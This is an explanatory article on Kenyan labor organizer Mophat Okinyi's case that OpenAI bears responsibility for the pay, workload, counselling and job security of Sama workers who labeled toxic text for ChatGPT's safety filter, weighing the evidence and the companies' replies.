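# Mophat Okinyi's case that AI companies are accountable for their outsourced safety workers

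## Who Okinyi is and how his work helped make ChatGPT safer

Mophat Okinyi is a Kenyan labor organizer who argues that AI companies are accountable for the workers who make their products safe, even when another firm employs those workers. His main example is OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Okinyi spent about five months on a project that helped OpenAI filter violent and sexual text, and he holds the company responsible for the low pay, insecure employment and psychological harm that he says came with the job.

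OpenAI paid Sama, an outsourcing firm, which hired and paid Okinyi and the other workers in Nairobi, Kenya. OpenAI never employed him. Much of the dispute comes from this arrangement, since few people doubt that an employer is responsible for conditions in its own offices.

At Sama, Okinyi was a quality analyst, a senior worker who checked the labels junior colleagues had put on passages of text. In July 2023 he was one of four former Sama workers who asked Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms. He also helped start a union for content moderators and data workers, became its chairperson, and co-founded Techworker Community Africa (TCA), an organisation that informs and represents African data workers. TIME named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI (*Mophat Okinyi*, 2024). As of 2026, Sundance Collab's *Mophat Okinyi*, a biography on the teaching site of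 an American film institute, gives his position as founder and CEO of TCA. It does not mention the union post, which he still held in December 2024. He also appears in Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*.

### The firm in between

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit named Samasource, and it became a for-profit business in 2019. Its headquarters were in San Francisco, but most of its workers were elsewhere. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) was the TIME investigation that first made the OpenAI project public. It reported that Sama employed workers in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for clients such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Sama marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

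The marketing drew on impact sourcing, an idea from development policy. Companies would hire young people from poor neighborhoods to do digital work for foreign clients, pay them formal wages, train them, and expect them to move on to something better. Vota (2026), writing as a former believer in the idea, reports in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that the Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its Kenyan work between 2009 and 2015. He also recalls a 2017 meeting in New York at which Samasource said its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. According to notes from that meeting, clients had told researchers that the social impact was "the cherry on top", which suggests that they were mainly buying something else.

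Sama's claim to do good had some basis, though. Vota describes a randomized trial in which the MIT economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. Those who got only the training showed no gain after two and a half years, so the benefit seems to have come from the job rather than the course. This is decent evidence that work at Sama was better than what most applicants would otherwise have found, but it concerns Sama's jobs in general and does not settle whether reading abusive text all day was safe or fairly paid.

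Sama sold both data labeling and content moderation, which are easy to confuse. Data labeling means sorting examples into categories by hand so that a model can learn the categories. Much of this work was harmless. Richard Mathenge, who later led Okinyi's team, began by picking out pedestrians and vehicles in laser scans for self-driving cars. Content moderation means reviewing what users post on a platform and removing what breaks its rules. Sama did this for Facebook until early 2023.

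Okinyi labeled data for OpenAI, but TIME and Sundance Collab call him a "former content moderator", and so does he. In CERECK's *AI, digital colonialism & social mobilization in Africa* (2024), an interview with a research centre on the Congo, he speaks of having moderated content for ChatGPT. In every account that describes his tasks, he worked on OpenAI's text, but a reader who knows about Sama's Facebook contract could easily conclude that he moderated Facebook. The loose usage is understandable, since the two jobs involve similar material and the union includes people from both. The distinction matters for his argument because Facebook's moderators have their own dispute with a different client company.

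In April 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 staff in Nairobi after it lost its contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). On November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the firm was winding down and selling its assets. This is a problem for the view that only the direct employer is responsible, because that employer will soon no longer exist.

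### From a passage of text to a filter

GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT, wrote fluent prose but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, where such material is common. Removing it by hand was impractical because, as Perrigo notes, even a team of hundreds would have needed decades to read through the dataset.

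OpenAI set out to automate the reading by building a toxicity classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a passage of text is violent, hateful or sexual. Facebook and other social media companies had already shown that this could work. But a classifier learns its categories from examples that people have to sort first.

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages. The Wall Street Journal podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), based on interviews with Okinyi (spelled "Mofat Okini" in its automatic transcript) and two colleagues, reports that OpenAI took some passages, written by people, from the worst parts of the internet, and that AI systems generated others. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the passages before sending them. At first the passages were at most two sentences long, but later they ran to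 five or six paragraphs. Perrigo gives a range of about 100 words to well over 1,000.

Sama divided the workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Okinyi was on the sexual content team. Perrigo, who saw internal documents from both companies, counted around three dozen workers in all, while The Wall Street Journal reported about 50. Neither explains the difference. The higher figure may include team leaders or people who joined for only part of the project, but this is a guess.

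Most of the workers were agents, Sama's most junior grade. An agent read each passage and assigned it a category and sometimes a subcategory. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, based on interviews with Mathenge and Okinyi, lists child sexual abuse, erotic content, illegal content, and nonsexual content among their team's options. A classifier also needs examples of what it should let through, such as nonsexual content, or it will flag everything.

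Then the passage went to a quality analyst such as Okinyi, who checked whether the agent had labeled it correctly. Without this check, agents could label similar passages differently, and the classifier would learn from contradictory examples and make worse judgments. Okinyi had to read the passages to check their labels, so his senior position did not protect him from the material. TIME describes his job as reading and labeling thousands of such texts.

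Some passages did not fit OpenAI's categories. In March 2022 an agent read a story whose depiction of consent changed partway through, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. This small episode suggests that labeling was not just mechanical work, because the agent had to interpret the text.

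The workers told The Wall Street Journal that at first they did not know the client was OpenAI, and that throughout the project they were unsure what they were helping to build. Sama ended the contracts eight months early and delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022. ChatGPT came out that November.

By then OpenAI had started using the classifier. In ChatGPT, it checks what the chatbot has written and can block toxic text before the user sees it. OpenAI could also use it to remove toxic passages from the text it collects to train future models.

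An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed both uses to Perrigo, saying that Sama's employees in Kenya contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which was eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work also helped OpenAI remove toxic data from training sets. Okinyi's claim that he helped make ChatGPT safe is the firmest part of his case because OpenAI agrees with it.

It is harder to say how much he and his colleagues contributed, because OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and Perrigo could not establish whether others labeled data for the same project. The protection also does not extend equally to everyone. Karen Hao, the reporter behind the podcast, points out that OpenAI did most of its safety work on ChatGPT in English, so someone who writes to it in Swahili, the native language of one of the men who labeled the text, is more likely to get the sort of content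 that the filter should catch.

### Did Okinyi train ChatGPT?

Press accounts often say that the Sama workers "trained" ChatGPT, and some say they did so through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a chatbot writes several answers to the same request, and people judge which are better. A second model learns to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that the second model scores its answers higher.

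At Sama, Okinyi's team sorted passages into categories. The result was a separate detector that checks the chatbot's text. A company could build such a detector without altering the chatbot.

TheWrap treats the two as the same. It describes RLHF as a process in which bots improve "as humans label content" and presents Mathenge's team as an example. But it describes the team's daily work as sorting explicit text into a list of categories. The workers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal describe the same work, as do the documents and interviews behind Perrigo's investigation. No one at Sama rates a chatbot's answers in any of these accounts. AI systems had written some of the passages, but the workers decided which category each passage belonged to, not whether it was a good answer to a question.

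The phrase "trained ChatGPT" is defensible in a weaker sense. If the classifier removed toxic text from training data, the labels had some indirect influence on the models trained on the remaining text. It is more careful, though, to say that Okinyi helped build ChatGPT's filter. This weakens his argument little, because he only needs to show that OpenAI's product depended on the work in some important way, and a chatbot that produced abuse on request would have been very difficult to sell.

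### The union and Techworker Community Africa

After the OpenAI project ended, Okinyi did other work at Sama before leaving at the end of 2022. By mid-2023 he had begun to organize and had found, at another company, a data job that did not involve toxic material.

The union dates from May 2023. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, it had more than 150 founding members, who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The established Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them. One of the founders told The Wall Street Journal that the idea came from meeting people at other outsourcing companies who had the same experiences. Sources call the union either the Content Moderators Union or the African Content Moderators Union. By September 2024, with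 Okinyi as chairperson, it had grown to more than 400 workers at several companies, according to TIME, which calls it the first union in Africa designed to protect AI data workers. It was still seeking official registration from the Kenyan authorities then.

Techworker Community Africa (TCA) is a separate organisation. TIME writes that Okinyi founded it in 2024 with his own savings, while TCA's website lists five founders: Okinyi, Mathenge, Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. TCA teaches workers and students about their rights, helps them avoid precarious short-term contracts, and campaigns for better wages and mental-health support. Okinyi reasons that workers who do not know their rights are easy to exploit.

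The size of Techworker Community Africa (TCA) is uncertain. The introduction to the CERECK interview says that TCA represents more than 400 workers, but Okinyi then puts it at "4000 plus". The lower number matches what TIME had reported for the union three months earlier, so the interviewer may have attached it to the wrong organization. The higher number is TCA's own, but nobody explains whom it counts. TCA calls itself a "4,000+ strong collective" and also offers customers teams of up to that size, so the figure could equally refer to members, people available for hire, or a loose network. The union's 400 is the better measure of how many workers Okinyi has organized.

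TCA is a business as well as an NGO. It sells data work and content moderation in what it describes as an equitable exchange of labor. This gives Okinyi a commercial interest in the failings of firms like Sama. It also shows that he does not want the work to stop. He told The Wall Street Journal that he was very proud of his part in keeping ChatGPT safe, but that he kept asking himself whether it had been worth what he got in return.

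## Pay, workload, counselling and job security: what is agreed and what is disputed

Okinyi earned a monthly salary, with a bonus for reading explicit material. The best evidence about conditions on the project comes from Perrigo, who saw payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four Sama employees. The documents settle some questions about pay, but on workload and counselling Perrigo relies on the four employees, who spoke anonymously. Okinyi and Mathenge later gave interviews under their own names, but they may have been among the four, so their interviews may not add new witnesses.

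### Pay

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Perrigo found this rate in the contracts, and CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* reports that the American programme 60 Minutes also saw it in documents. Neither company disputes it.

The accounts agree less on what the workers took home. Three employees told Perrigo that agents had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo puts an agent's take-home pay at $1.32 to $1.44 an hour and a quality analyst's at up to $2, if the analyst met every target. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, which starts only 14 cents above Perrigo's lowest figure, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top.

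At the client's rate, a nine-hour shift comes to $112.50. An agent took home about $12 of that, and an analyst such as Okinyi at most $18. Sama's highest pay figure comes to $33.66 a shift, less than a third of the client's rate.

The rest was not all profit, according to Sama, which told Perrigo that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. If so, OpenAI may have paid the rate only for agents' hours, with no separate $112.50 for Okinyi's shift. Even if every agent had a full-time analyst, the two would take home about $30 between them, leaving $82.50 of the payment for the agent's shift to cover team leaders, taxes, benefits, offices and profit. Sama gave no breakdown, so its margin is unknown.

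The size of the contracts also suggests that OpenAI may have spent well under $112.50 per worker per day, which is the price of a billed shift. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI put their value at about $150,000 after they ended early. At the full rate, 36 people working 20 nine-hour shifts a month for four months would have cost about $324,000. Some people may have worked on the project only briefly, or Sama may have billed only for agents.

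Mathenge gave a lower figure than Perrigo, telling TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. He may have been leaving out the bonus. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, an agent's salary comes to about 94 cents an hour, or about $1.33 with the bonus.

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so Perrigo compares their pay with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour. Agents took home less than that, while an analyst who met every target took home more. Legal minimums normally apply before tax, though, and Perrigo's pay figures are after tax, so the agents' shortfall was probably smaller than it looks.

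Sama defended its pay as good by local standards. In January 2023 it told Quartz Africa that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month ($210 to $323), more than double Kenya's minimum wage and "well above the living wage". Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI* quotes the statement. The monthly range is hard to reconcile with the hourly range that Sama gave Perrigo the same month. At 180 hours a month, $3.74 an hour would be about $673, twice the top of the monthly range. The hourly range may include senior staff whom the monthly one leaves out, but Sama did not explain the difference. Sama must also have had a much lower legal minimum in mind than the receptionist's rate, which works out at about $274 a month, because $210 is more than double the minimum wage only if that minimum is below $105.

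The living-wage claim is doubtful for a different reason. A living wage is an estimate of what people need for a basic but decent life, and it can be well above the legal minimum. Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) found in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* that Sama treated its own living-wage figures as a guideline and that actual wages could be substantially lower. Sama then promised to pay everyone a living wage from September 2023, which meant raises of up to 15%. This suggests that not all its staff were already well above a living wage in January.

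Part of the disagreement is about whom the wage should support. Fairwork (2025) reports that Sama left dependents' food costs out of its living wage calculation. A salary could therefore meet Sama's standard and still not feed a family. In August 2025 Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings (about $238), still below independent estimates that include dependents. Prices were different in 2021, so this comparison does not establish the right figure for that year, but it does make "well above the living wage" hard to accept without seeing the calculation.

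### Workload

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages per nine-hour shift. Sama said it asked for 70. The table shows what each number would mean for an agent who took home the lowest pay, $11.88 a shift, and worked 20 shifts a month.

| Passages per shift | Time for each passage | Take-home pay per passage | Passages per month |
|---|---|---|---|
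| 70 (Sama) | 7 min 43 s | 17 cents | 1,400 |
| 150 (workers, lower figure) | 3 min 36 s | 8 cents | 3,000 |
| 250 (workers, upper figure) | 2 min 10 s | 5 cents | 5,000 |

The workers were not paid by the passage, so pay per passage is useful only for comparing effort with reward. The number of passages is a better guide to how much disturbing text they read. If the workers are right, they read two to three and a half times as much as Sama says it asked them to.

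Okinyi gives a still higher number in the interview *The Human Cost of AI*, where he says he could classify more than 700 texts and paragraphs a day, or one about every 46 seconds. That pace is possible with passages of a sentence or two, like those OpenAI sent at the start, but not with passages of 1,000 words, which take most people around four minutes just to read. He may have been counting paragraphs separately or describing his busiest days. He was also checking labels that agents had already chosen, which is probably quicker than choosing them. For these reasons, 700 is not a safe estimate of the team's typical load.

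The change in length might also explain part of the gap between 70 and 250, since a reasonable target for two sentences would be far too high for six paragraphs. But Sama rejected the higher number outright and did not say that its target had changed.

What a company formally asks for can also differ from what a supervisor expects. The workers who spoke to CBS News, some of whom had labeled for Meta, said that Sama pushed them to finish faster than its clients required. Sama denies this, and OpenAI said it set no productivity targets. Workload remains the most straightforward factual conflict in the dispute. Daily logs from the labeling software would settle it, but neither side has cited any.

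### Harm and counselling

Okinyi told TheWrap that repeated exposure to explicit text gave him insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife saw him change and left him. He was still struggling with trauma when he gave the interview. All four employees who spoke to Perrigo described mental scars from the work. Okinyi and the three others who petitioned in July 2023 reported post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), paranoia, depression, anxiety, insomnia and sexual dysfunction, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*.

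The petitioners also wrote that they had no psychosocial support throughout the contract. Taken literally, this is probably false. Mathenge, one of the petitioners, had told TheWrap that a counsellor did eventually come, but asked only basic questions and did not seem qualified. Perrigo's interviewees said they had a right to see "wellness" counsellors, but that the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be more productive. Two said Sama offered only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Okinyi blames "corrupt leaders" for denying the team access to support. Most of this testimony fits a narrower but still serious complaint, that the support was inadequate and hard to use.

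Sama replied in 2023 that it was "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions. It said they could have both individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, who were available at any time. In 2024 it told TIME that workers had not raised claims of mental illness or family breakdown with it while they worked there, and repeated that counselling was always available.

Both sides agree that a counselling programme existed. They disagree about whether workers could get individual sessions and whether the counsellors were competent. Some statements from both sides could be true at once, since a therapist may be on call all day while an agent with a quota feels unable to leave the desk. Attendance records and the counsellors' licences would help settle the dispute, but Sama offers only assurances in the replies that journalists quote.

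The 2024 reply is weaker than it sounds. Workers may fall ill without telling their employer, particularly if they think they could lose their jobs for complaining, and in 2023 Sama staff told Cant and colleagues about a "culture of fear" that discouraged people from raising problems. If one worker did ask several times for individual counselling, somebody at Sama knew that worker wanted help. Sama also paid a monthly bonus because of the explicit content, so it knew this was not ordinary labeling.

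Testimony is good evidence that people suffered and of when it started, but weaker evidence of the cause. The project took place during the pandemic, when jobs in Nairobi were scarce, and money worries can also cause insomnia and anxiety. A proper test would compare the team's health before and after the project, or with that of Sama workers who spent the same months labeling pictures of roads. Without that, nobody can say how much the text he read contributed to Okinyi's depression, let alone to the end of his marriage.

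Some symptoms, however, point to a cause. One worker told Perrigo about recurring visions of a particular passage. A pandemic or a low salary could make those visions worse, but neither would explain why the worker kept seeing that passage.

The closest thing to clinical evidence concerns other Sama workers. Around 200 digital workers sued Sama and Meta over psychological harm, and Nathan Nkunzimana, a former Sama worker, told CBS News that a psychiatric evaluation had proved that "we are all sick". This suggests that a professional examined at least some of the plaintiffs. But many of them had seen images and video as well as text, plaintiffs are not a random sample of workers, and CBS News gives no diagnoses or numbers.

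Cant and colleagues heard detailed accounts of depression and burnout at Sama, and listed secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from repeated contact with disturbing material) as a major concern. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), workers describe constant anxiety about productivity scores, and a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region warns of lasting mental harm from reviewing footage of the war there. AlgorithmWatch sent out its survey through Telegram and WhatsApp groups and gives no sample size, so the survey cannot show how common such problems are. None of this research examined the OpenAI team. The findings make it more plausible that the work harmed Okinyi and some of his colleagues, but how many were harmed, and how badly, is unknown.

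### Job security

"Sama engaged us and other young Kenyans on temporary contracts," the petitioners wrote, adding that the contracts did not sufficiently describe the job. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) quotes this as part of their wider complaint that nobody properly told them what they would be reading.

The contracts are not public, so this is difficult to check. Okinyi has said that he passed some tests and then had two weeks of training, so he may have learned something about the material before he started. He does not say whether the training included any of it. Mathenge moved to the OpenAI project from another one at Sama. If Sama hired people for data labeling in general and assigned them to projects later, their contracts could easily have not mentioned explicit text. This is a guess, but it would mean the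 workers signed before anyone could have warned them.

OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty. Even if Sama offered this, opting out would have been hard for someone on a temporary contract who relied on the explicit-content bonus.

Accounts also differ on what happened when the project ended early. According to Musau, the petitioners said Sama sent them home although they were already ill. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* reports a further claim that Sama let them go without paying everything it owed. Perrigo found that most of the team moved to other work at Sama and some lost their jobs. Okinyi, one of the petitioners, was among those who stayed, so the account of being sent home does not fit all of them. The claim about unpaid money remains unresolved.

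Even those who stayed lost their bonus, which cut an agent's pay by almost 30%, from about $240 a month to about $170, before commission. One worker told Perrigo that when managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the team replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

The most systematic evidence on Sama's contracts comes from Fairwork, a research project coordinated from the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. It scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Sama invited the researchers in early 2023, and in April and May Cant and colleagues visited two of its offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda. They conducted 46 interviews, including some with current staff contacted through Sama and others with current and former staff found without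 its knowledge. The second group matters because workers put forward by their employer may be reluctant to criticise it. The sample was not meant to be representative.

At first Sama appeared to meet none of Fairwork's standards. Many workers were on contracts of one or three months, and some had been renewing them for years. Managers could drop a worker by letting a contract lapse, so workers felt pressure to catch up on their targets before the end date. Sama's top management said it had not known how widespread the one-month contracts were. After seeing the findings, Sama made 24 changes or commitments, including the option of one-year contracts for long projects, and Fairwork gave it 5 out of 10.

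That score is weak evidence about Okinyi's time on the OpenAI project, because the fieldwork took place more than a year after the project ended and after Sama had left content moderation. Sama also earned several of its points for changes it had only just made or promised. The initial findings are more relevant because they show that insecure contracts were common at the company soon after the project. They do not establish the terms that Okinyi signed.

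In the follow-up, Fairwork lowered the score to 3 out of 10. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments. One-year contracts had not become the default, and even workers with several years of service could not get permanent ones. Sama put workers "on the bench" between contracts, without wages or benefits, to wait for a renewal that might not come.

The fall from 5 to 3 does not necessarily mean conditions got worse. In 2025 Fairwork applied a stricter test, giving points only for changes already in practice, and it found that Sama had improved in some ways, such as matching contracts to the length of projects. The evidence also differed. Sama refused access to its Kenyan and Ugandan sites and did not approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, other contacts and a public call. People with grievances may have been more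 likely to respond. Still, the lack of permanent contracts is company policy and does not depend on who responded.

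## Why Okinyi holds OpenAI responsible, and how OpenAI and Sama answered

Okinyi has made his case piecemeal, mostly in interviews, and some parts of it come from his allies or from company documents. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. ChatGPT could not have been safe enough to sell without labels like the ones Okinyi checked.
2. OpenAI chose the text that the workers read and agreed the price of the work.
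3. OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, because similar work had already harmed social media moderators.
4. OpenAI gained from the work while the workers bore the cost.
5. So OpenAI has a duty to these workers, even though Sama employed them.

Okinyi himself says that the labels mattered and that the rewards were unequal. In an article he wrote with several others, he also criticised outsourcing as a way to avoid responsibility. The points about OpenAI's control and foresight are a reconstruction from Perrigo's documents and what Okinyi's allies say.

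### From the labels to a duty

OpenAI agrees that it needed the labels. It told Perrigo in January 2023 that classifying and filtering harmful material was "a necessary step" towards tools that can detect it. It also had commercial reasons to want them. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline days after launch because of its abusive remarks, and Hao told The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT became so popular partly because people felt comfortable that it would not make such remarks. Sama also promoted the importance of such work. For years a giant sign outside its Nairobi office called the firm "the soul of AI", according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. OpenAI could have bought its labels from other people, but whoever did the job would have had the same claim.

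OpenAI specified the subjects and reviewed the passages, so it knew what the workers would read before they did. It also agreed on the hourly rate but did not decide how Sama divided the money, so the case against OpenAI is stronger on psychological harm than on pay.

Okinyi's allies point to Facebook as a reason OpenAI should have expected harm. Martha Dark is a director of Foxglove, a British non-profit that backed the 2023 petition. She told ITWeb Africa that ChatGPT, like Facebook before it, owed its success to hidden and underpaid people who sift through toxic content. Okinyi makes a similar connection in The African Mirror's *Africa's data workers are being exploited by foreign tech firms*, which he wrote with the Edinburgh lecturer Mohammad Amir Anwar, Mathenge and two others. They mention the $85 million that Meta had to pay 10,000 content moderators after a Californian case in 2021.

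Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which told Perrigo it had understood that Sama would limit workers' exposure to explicit content and offer one-to-one counselling. Harmless work wouldn't need such precautions, so OpenAI must have known about the risk at the time, unless it formed this understanding only afterwards.

*He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023), which TheWrap also ran, quotes Okinyi as saying that "making it safe destroyed my family". He has also complained to CERECK that data workers earn wages "that do not reflect the value they create". In January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly in talks that would value it at $29 billion, while its contracts with Sama had been worth about $150,000.

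This comparison proves less than it seems to, because pay rarely reflects the value of the finished product and nobody can say what share of ChatGPT's value came from the filter. It is more useful for showing what OpenAI could afford. Another $150,000, which was probably within OpenAI's means even in 2021, would have doubled the budget and could have paid for shorter shifts and better counselling.

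The last step of the argument is the hardest, because benefiting from someone's work, as everyone who uses ChatGPT does, does not normally make you responsible for how their employer treats them. Okinyi and his co-authors write that firms sometimes outsource to evade local rules and responsibility for workers' welfare. Nothing in Perrigo's documents shows that OpenAI had this motive, but the argument requires only the principle, roughly, that a company which orders work it knows to be dangerous must make sure that someone protects the people doing it. Most of us would accept that a landlord who hires a firm to remove asbestos should ask whether the workers have masks, even though the landlord does not employ them.

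In their article, Okinyi and his co-authors welcome a Kenyan bill that they read as making outsourcing firms responsible for any claim their employees raise. Fairwork fears that the same bill could limit those firms' liability. Supporting the bill doesn't contradict holding OpenAI responsible, because Sama and OpenAI can both be responsible. But a law that covered only the outsourcing firm would be of little use to Sama's workers once Sama closes.

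### "Digital colonialism"

Okinyi calls the wider pattern "digital colonialism", which he defined to CERECK as practices by which large tech companies "exploit the labor, resources, and markets of the Global South without equitable returns". He includes underpaid data work, the extraction of raw materials, the harvesting of Africans' data, and AI systems that fail to reflect the societies they affect. Others also use the phrase. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development* (Salami, 2024) likens the present situation to colonisers' power over African labor and territory in the nineteenth century.

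The complaint about taking Africans' data has little to do with the OpenAI project, because the text came from the internet and from AI systems. The complaint about labor clearly applies, and so does the one about representation, since the filter that Kenyans helped build probably works less well in Swahili.

Okinyi traces digital colonialism back to the slave trade. His comparison is mainly about African leaders. Slave traders gave chiefs goods in exchange for people, he says, and tech companies now lobby senior officials for policies that shield them from accountability, under the "illusion" of job creation. Some evidence suggests that Kenya's government courts these companies. CBS News reports that President William Ruto has offered them financial incentives. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) quotes Kings Korodi, another co-founder of TCA, who thinks the state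 lags on labor protection because it wants outsourcing investment.

But a government facing very high youth unemployment has ordinary reasons to want investment, and Sama's workers could resign. The analogy with slavery probably puts off some readers, and Okinyi's case against OpenAI does not depend on it. The colonial framing is more useful for answering the claim that Sama paid the going rate. If wages in Nairobi are low partly because of an unequal history, paying the going rate does not by itself show that the deal was fair.

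### OpenAI's replies

In January 2023 OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task and that only specially trained staff would handle sensitive material.

If OpenAI set no targets, it is not to blame for the pace of the work, but it still chose the text. The claim that Sama was responsible only restates the arrangement that Okinyi objects to. The point about safeguards is a better defence, because a company that reasonably relied on its supplier's promises is less to blame when the supplier breaks them. Whether OpenAI relied on Sama's promises reasonably depends on what it did to confirm them.

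In May, OpenAI told Kantrowitz that it had chosen Sama partly for its "commitment to good practices", which is plausible given how Sama marketed itself. OpenAI also said it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama then said it was leaving content moderation. OpenAI did not say when it asked. Sama announced its exit in January 2023, ten months after delivering its last labels, so the request may well have come too late to help anyone on the project.

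OpenAI also told Kantrowitz that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. In July it told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known the workers received only a small fraction of this. OpenAI is unlikely to have expected them to receive all of it, and more likely never asked what they earned.

Also in July, replying to the petition, OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that this was "challenging work", that the annotators' efforts had been "immensely valuable", and that it establishes and shares its own ethical and wellness standards for them. It did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims. In January OpenAI had assigned mental health care to Sama, but a company that writes wellness standards for annotators has accepted some responsibility for their care.

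If nobody checks such standards, they may still do some good, because an honest supplier will try to follow them, but the client is not entitled to say that the workers were safe. By 2025, Sama had a written policy that protected the right to join a union, yet one worker told Fairwork that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice". A client who read only the policy would have missed this. In the replies that journalists quote, OpenAI does not say whether it visited Sama's offices, looked at payslips or spoke to workers privately. It could have reported what it found if it did any of these things; otherwise, its understanding of the safeguards rested on Sama's word.

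In September 2024, TIME reported that OpenAI had said it was not aware of the working conditions and no longer worked with Sama. Two months later, OpenAI told CBS News that it was committed to fair wages and access to counselling.

OpenAI plausibly didn't know about the work's psychological impact. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that its own leadership had been unaware of it, and a client in San Francisco would normally know less than Sama's managers. But ignorance is a weak excuse when the risk is foreseeable and asking is easy. OpenAI's researchers took labeling questions from Sama's staff, so OpenAI had a way to reach the workers.

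OpenAI's supplier code of conduct, updated on October 15, 2026, goes much further than any of these statements. Firms that label data for OpenAI must disclose psychologically unsafe work during recruitment, use measures such as task rotation or exposure limits, and let workers decline unsafe tasks without retaliation. Subcontracted workers can report concerns to OpenAI anonymously. OpenAI also cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should try to prevent harm linked to their products through suppliers, even if they did not contribute to it. Okinyi's argument depends on a similar principle.

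The code would still have left gaps for someone in his position. It protects a worker who declines a task from losing "legally owed pay", but that might not include a bonus for explicit material. It mentions "fair compensation" but sets no wage above the legal minimum. The rules also date from 2026, so they don't show how OpenAI supervised Sama in 2021.

### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images. A billing document that Perrigo saw shows that OpenAI paid $787.50 for a sample of 1,400 images, or about 56 cents each. It lists some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse.

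The two companies disagree about how this happened. Sama says its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" after the work had begun. OpenAI calls it a miscommunication. It says it never intended anyone to collect this material and did not open the images once it learned of the problem. OpenAI first told Perrigo that the batch included the category and later said it could not confirm this, perhaps because the first statement relied on Sama's labels. The instructions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI wrote them badly or Sama misread them. Sama accepted some of the blame, saying that its staff had not vetted the request properly and that it had dismissed people over it.

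Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labeling, eight months early, and gave the illegal categories as its reason. But four employees told Perrigo that, according to their managers, TIME's February 14 investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook had prompted the decision. Three days after the investigation came out, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Perrigo also wrote the Facebook investigation, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* mentions, so he is describing the effects of his own reporting. Still, Gonzalez's message and its date are good evidence for the managers' account.

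Both explanations could be true. It seems less likely that Sama acted mainly to spare its staff disturbing material, the reason one worker remembers from the announcement. Sama gave up its OpenAI contracts but kept moderating for Facebook, under a $3.9 million contract, for about another year. It says it spent that year helping clients move their work elsewhere, but a quarrel over illegal images, or a wish to drop a small and embarrassing client, better explains why it dropped OpenAI first.

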